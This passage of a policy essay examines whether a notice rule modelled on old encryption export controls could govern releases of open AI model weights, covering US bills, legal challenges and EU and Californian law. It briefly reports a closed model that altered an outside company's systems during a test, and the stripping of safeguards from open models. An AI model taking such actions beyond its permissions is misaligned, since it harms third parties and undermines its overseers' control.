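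This weakens one of BIS's reasons for exempting open weights in 2025, that they lagged well behind closed ones. The evidence is mostly about cybersecurity, and open models may lag further behind in other fields. The evidence also doesn't affect BIS's argument about the benefits of openness. But BIS had promised to watch for this kind of change.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. This would help officials find out where companies are using a model, while the encryption notice told them where someone had published code. The chairmen did not propose a notice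 for open releases.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make AI developers report to the government or the public, but they differ in what triggers the duty.

The strictest proposal for open models, from 2025, would prohibit anyone from deploying a very large model, including by open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The proposal is much closer to a licence than to a notice, since a developer who did not cooperate could not publish.

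A June 2026 discussion draft would require leading developers to publish, before releasing a new model, the risks they assessed, what they found and how they responded. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Officials would learn of a release in advance, but developers would have to do far more work than an encryption notice requires.

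In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed independent audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The stated purpose of their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill introduced by Representative Moran, would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS lists unauthorised access to model weights among these incidents, so developers would have to report a theft of their weights, but apparently not a deliberate public release.

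By contrast, a bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would exempt fully open-source models from its disclosure rules, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*.

### No standing notice rule

| Date | Measure | Did it cover open weights? | What did developers have to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | NTIA report | It recommended monitoring them | Nothing |
| September 2024 | BIS reporting proposal | Yes, above the training threshold | Notify BIS, had the rule taken effect |
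| January 2025 | ECCN 4E091 | No | Obtain a licence to export closed weights, had the rule survived |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Reportedly not, under the August framework | Nothing, but they could submit models for review |
| 12–30 June 2026 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access |

For two and a half years, federal policy has alternated between exempting models and suddenly prohibiting access to them. Open weights have been exempt throughout. The only prohibition that took effect covered two closed models and lasted 18 days.

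If officials became worried about an American open-weight model, they would have few options between these extremes. They could ask the developer to wait, or send an "is informed" letter before the release. No court has decided whether such a letter could stop a developer from publishing. A letter sent after the release would come too late, because the developer would no longer control the weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). To act in time, officials would have to know the release was coming, and no export rule requires the developer to tell them.

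## Could a notice govern the release of open model weights?

A notice modelled on the encryption email would tell officials that a release was coming or had just happened. Several writers have drawn lessons for open models from the old encryption controls, but nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to copy the notice. The rule below is therefore an illustration, which combines the encryption rule with thresholds BIS has used for AI.

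### An illustrative rule

The duty to send a notice could fall on whoever first makes a set of weights public, as it does with encryption code. Websites that host the files and users who copy them would not have to send one.

Choosing a trigger is harder, because no single feature sorts models as neatly as the use of a non-standard cipher, which is close to a yes-or-no question, sorts encryption programs. The simplest candidate is training computation, which the developer already knows, and BIS's 2025 figure of 10^26 operations is an obvious place to start. Castro (2024) objected that no evidence tied any such threshold to new risks, in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, comments to NTIA for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A computing threshold could also miss an efficiently trained model with dangerous abilities.

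The rule could therefore also require notice when a model scores above a set level on a named test, such as a test of building cyberattack tools. A developer could avoid this requirement by not running the test, which is a reason to keep the computing threshold as well. Some developers already publish very little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that Meta released its most advanced open models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

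The email would give the web address, the release date, the training computation and any scores on the named tests. It should also include a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that officials could detect swapped files. They could not do so from the encryption notice. The email would go to BIS. Under the encryption rule a copy also went to the NSA, but here it could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models.

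Modified versions need their own threshold. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025. If officials spent an hour on each, the work would take about 100 people a full year. The rule could use another BIS figure and require a new notice only when someone used more than 2 × 10^25 operations to further train a published model.

That would exempt almost everyone. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the 2025 rule, points out that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically uses a tiny fraction of the original computation. Versions with their safeguards removed would also be exempt. But officials should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards from any open model, so they could test the original without them and not require notices for modified versions.

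The encryption rule can be enforced because unreported code stays on the control list. An AI notice couldn't simply copy this approach, because BIS has abandoned the one classification written for model weights. The notice would need its own penalty or a new classification.

A notice rule for open weights might also need a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that courts would require Congress to authorise any scheme for approving AI models, because agencies may not settle questions of great importance under old, general statutes. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open weights. A notice rule would require much less power than an approval scheme, so BIS might be able to adopt one without Congress, but it would be extending its regulations to weights they now exclude.

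### One model under three versions

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software, and the company plans to post the weights on 1 June.

| Version | What do officials learn? | What can they still do? | What does the developer lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day notice | The contents of the email, as the weights go online | Download the model, test it and warn software makers | Very little time |
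| Notice 30 days ahead, no veto | The same facts by 2 May, and their own test results before release | Warn software makers early, or ask the company to wait | Up to a month, and some secrecy about its plans |
| Notice 30 days ahead, with a veto | The same | Forbid the release | Possibly the whole release |

The same-day notice would apply the encryption rule to weights. Officials would probably learn little from it, because companies usually publicise their big models in advance, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. They would learn more when an obscure developer's model did unexpectedly well on a dangerous task.

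An advance notice couldn't just give a web address, because the weights wouldn't be posted yet. The company would have to give officials a copy of the weights or let them use the model on the company's computers. Testing the model would also take far longer than checking a web page. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could last up to 30 days, which suggests that its designers thought a month was enough, at least for closed models.

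Holding unreleased weights would also make the government a target for theft. When BIS proposed quarterly reports from AI developers in 2024, it asked for comments on how to store the information because it was sensitive, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024). Weights would be more sensitive than reports about them. Testing the weights on the company's computers would avoid this risk.

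Officials without a veto could also use other powers to block an open release during the month's notice, unless the rule prohibited this. For example, they could send the developer an "is informed" letter requiring a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary testing programme became a licensing regime within weeks. It cites the order against Fable and the apparent restriction of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

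If the rule expressly let officials veto a release, the notice would in effect be a licence application, because the developer could publish only if officials decided not to stop it.

### The case for a notice

The encryption notice replaced a licence requirement, so publishers gained a great deal by sending an email. Developers of open-weight models now need neither a licence nor a notice, so even a simple notice would be a new duty. They would have little reason to welcome it unless they got something in return.

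Legal certainty could give developers a reason to accept a waiting period. After the sudden order against Anthropic, a developer of open weights may reasonably fear a similar letter. A rule could guarantee that once a developer had given notice and waited 30 days, its weights would be outside the EAR and no official could require a licence for that release. In return for a month's delay, the developer would get a fixed publication date. A same-day notice does not protect the developer before the weights go online.

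Early notice benefits the public by giving defenders time to prepare. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need the stronger model first, because if attackers get it at the same time, they can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

According to a commentary in Lawfare, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. Software makers who can use the best closed models may therefore often have months to find the flaws that a new open model could exploit. An extra month before release would then matter less. It would matter most when an open model matched or overtook the closed ones, or when only a few companies had access to the best closed model.

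A month's notice also helps more against some dangers than others. Software makers can repair a flaw in days or weeks, but nobody can prepare a population for a new pathogen that quickly.

The remaining benefit of a notice is the record it would create. NTIA and BIS both promised to monitor open models, and a register of release dates, training computation and test scores would help them do it. Even with a few extra facts, the email should not take long to write. The register would be less useful for tracing misuse, because the checksum of a modified model would no longer match the one on record.

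### Releases that a notice would miss

Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can take back published weights. The same was true of encryption code, and this limit is mainly an argument for early notice.

Foreign developers are a bigger problem, because an American rule might not bind the Chinese companies whose models are widely downloaded. A same-day notice rule would lose little by not covering them, since officials would still hear about major foreign releases from the news. An advance notice rule would lose its main benefit for those models, and it would make American developers wait a month when their Chinese competitors would not have to.

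The government could put part of the duty on platforms. Hugging Face, for instance, might have to ask anyone uploading a model above the threshold to confirm that they had sent the notice. That would cover foreign developers who wanted the platform's audience, though they could host the weights elsewhere.

### Does the lesson of encryption apply to AI?

According to Castro, officials found the encryption controls impractical because criminals and adversaries got the software anyway. They also found them counterproductive because the controls made it harder for Americans to protect their data and kept American companies from building strong encryption into their products. Castro expects restrictions on open models to fail in the same way, and wants the government to regulate particular high-risk uses instead. The R Street Institute, another think tank, also cited the encryption controls when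 it urged NTIA to show humility.

The point about impracticality applies well to weights, which people can copy as easily as code. The point about counterproductive rules depends on what the technology does. Encryption mostly protects its user, and the government feared losing its ability to eavesdrop. A capable model can give an attacker a skill he lacked, and his victims may never have used the model.

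The contrast is weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can use a model to find and fix the same flaw that a criminal would use it to exploit, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen has a much larger advantage over the people who would have to respond. Castro is right that restrictions will leak, but the encryption precedent gives little reason to think the leaks will be as harmless for AI models as they were for encryption.

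In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls on Congress to require safety reviews for both open and closed models and to ban those that fail. One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why open weights should exempt that version from the same testing.

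The usual reply is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training a copy on their outputs. But the company running a closed model can watch for this and close the account, which nobody can do for a model on a stranger's computer. Testing an open model is still worthwhile if the testers assume that someone will remove its safeguards.

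On enforcement, MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that a US ban could reach both. Such a ban would probably keep ordinary businesses from using a banned model, but it would do less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy and a computer abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore services are the real gap in enforcement and hopes that cooperation with China can narrow that gap.

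A notice alone would satisfy neither Castro, who opposes rules that target sharing models rather than using them, nor MacCarthy, who thinks a review without a ban is ineffective. Industry might be easier to persuade. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 companies and organisations signed a letter against "broad or premature restrictions" on open weights, but a same-day notice would restrict very little.

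### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are generally not speech, because people use them to make a computer do something and not to express ideas to each other. Even an expert cannot read a list of billions of numbers. Weights may reveal how a model works, but Rozenshtein argues that this does not make them speech, just as a padlock is not speech even though handing someone one is an excellent way to explain the lock. The padlock comparison comes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr.

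Rozenshtein, writing with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, adds that no human writes the weights either. Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in Bernstein's case, but the panel's opinion, since withdrawn, left that question open.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes nearly the opposite view. Paradis argues that the algorithms that run a language model are instructions, which the government may regulate fairly freely, while the weights are data that encode a body of human speech. Developers choose that speech much as an editor would, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.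 Paradis also thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read weights, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD either.

The CD comparison shows that unreadable data can carry speech, but a CD player plays a song that someone recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody wrote. The argument about editorial choice is stronger, though it applies better to a rule about what a model may say than to one triggered by computing power or hacking ability. Paradis relies partly on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in the NetChoice cases, which concerned social media companies' control over their feeds. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* treats the same decision as a warning, because almost every justice doubted that using AI tools counted as protected speech in that setting.

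Users may have First Amendment rights even if developers do not. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the amendment covers what models produce. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, but notes that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. That seems prudent, since a court could strike down the whole system if the government wrongly assumed the protections were unnecessary.

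### Giving notice and asking permission

If weights are speech, a notice rule that lets the government veto a release is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think courts could still accept it if officials had clear standards and had to decide promptly, the developer had access to a court, and the government had to justify any refusal. The Bernstein panel found that the encryption licence lacked most of these safeguards. Mark and Scher add that a court might not insist on them if it thought the scheme applied regardless of what the speech was about.

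A same-day notice does not delay publication, so it is hard to call it a prior restraint. The 30-day notice is harder to classify because it gives officials no discretion but still forbids publication for a month. A developer could argue that the law silenced it for that month. The government could answer that the wait applies equally to everyone and has nothing to do with any message. That argument would be stronger if the wait were no longer than testing required.

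Every version also raises the question of whether the government may force a developer to say something. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the answer depends on which test a court applies. Courts usually uphold laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. They may instead demand that a required disclosure be no more extensive than necessary, or apply strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

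Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging in court a California law, AB 2013, that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he chose the middle test over the lenient one and said that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

An export notice goes to an agency and not to the public, which should help the government but may not be enough. The Ninth Circuit blocked another California law that made online services report on risks to children, even though the reports were for state officials, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts and avoid judgments. The illustrative rule therefore does not require a statement that the model is dangerous, which would be a judgment rather than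 a fact such as a web address, a checksum or a test score.

Courts have accepted heavier duties than sending an email. Mark and Scher cite a Second Circuit decision upholding a requirement that some developers of trading software register with a federal regulator. A factual same-day notice would probably survive a court challenge whether or not weights are speech. The legal risk grows if the rule adds a longer waiting period or gives officials more power to refuse a release.

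### Notice duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union already has a notice rule that covers open models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties unless they pose systemic risk.

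The notice is triggered by training rather than release, so the Commission can hear about a model well before anyone publishes it. According to the Act's preamble, early information is especially important for planned open releases because the rules are harder to enforce afterwards. But the notice is part of a stricter system in which the developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues describe it as focusing on safeguards before release, because developers can hardly monitor open weights later.

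California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closer to a same-day notice. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report, which includes the release date and intended uses, by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not exempt open weights, and it gives the state no power to block a release. Sokhansanj and Arnold say New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements.

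These laws make a federal same-day notice less valuable, since federal officials can already read a report posted on a Californian website. But they do not give the early warning that the EU rule does. An American company that trains a large open model for release in Europe must tell the Commission about it in advance, but does not have to tell BIS.
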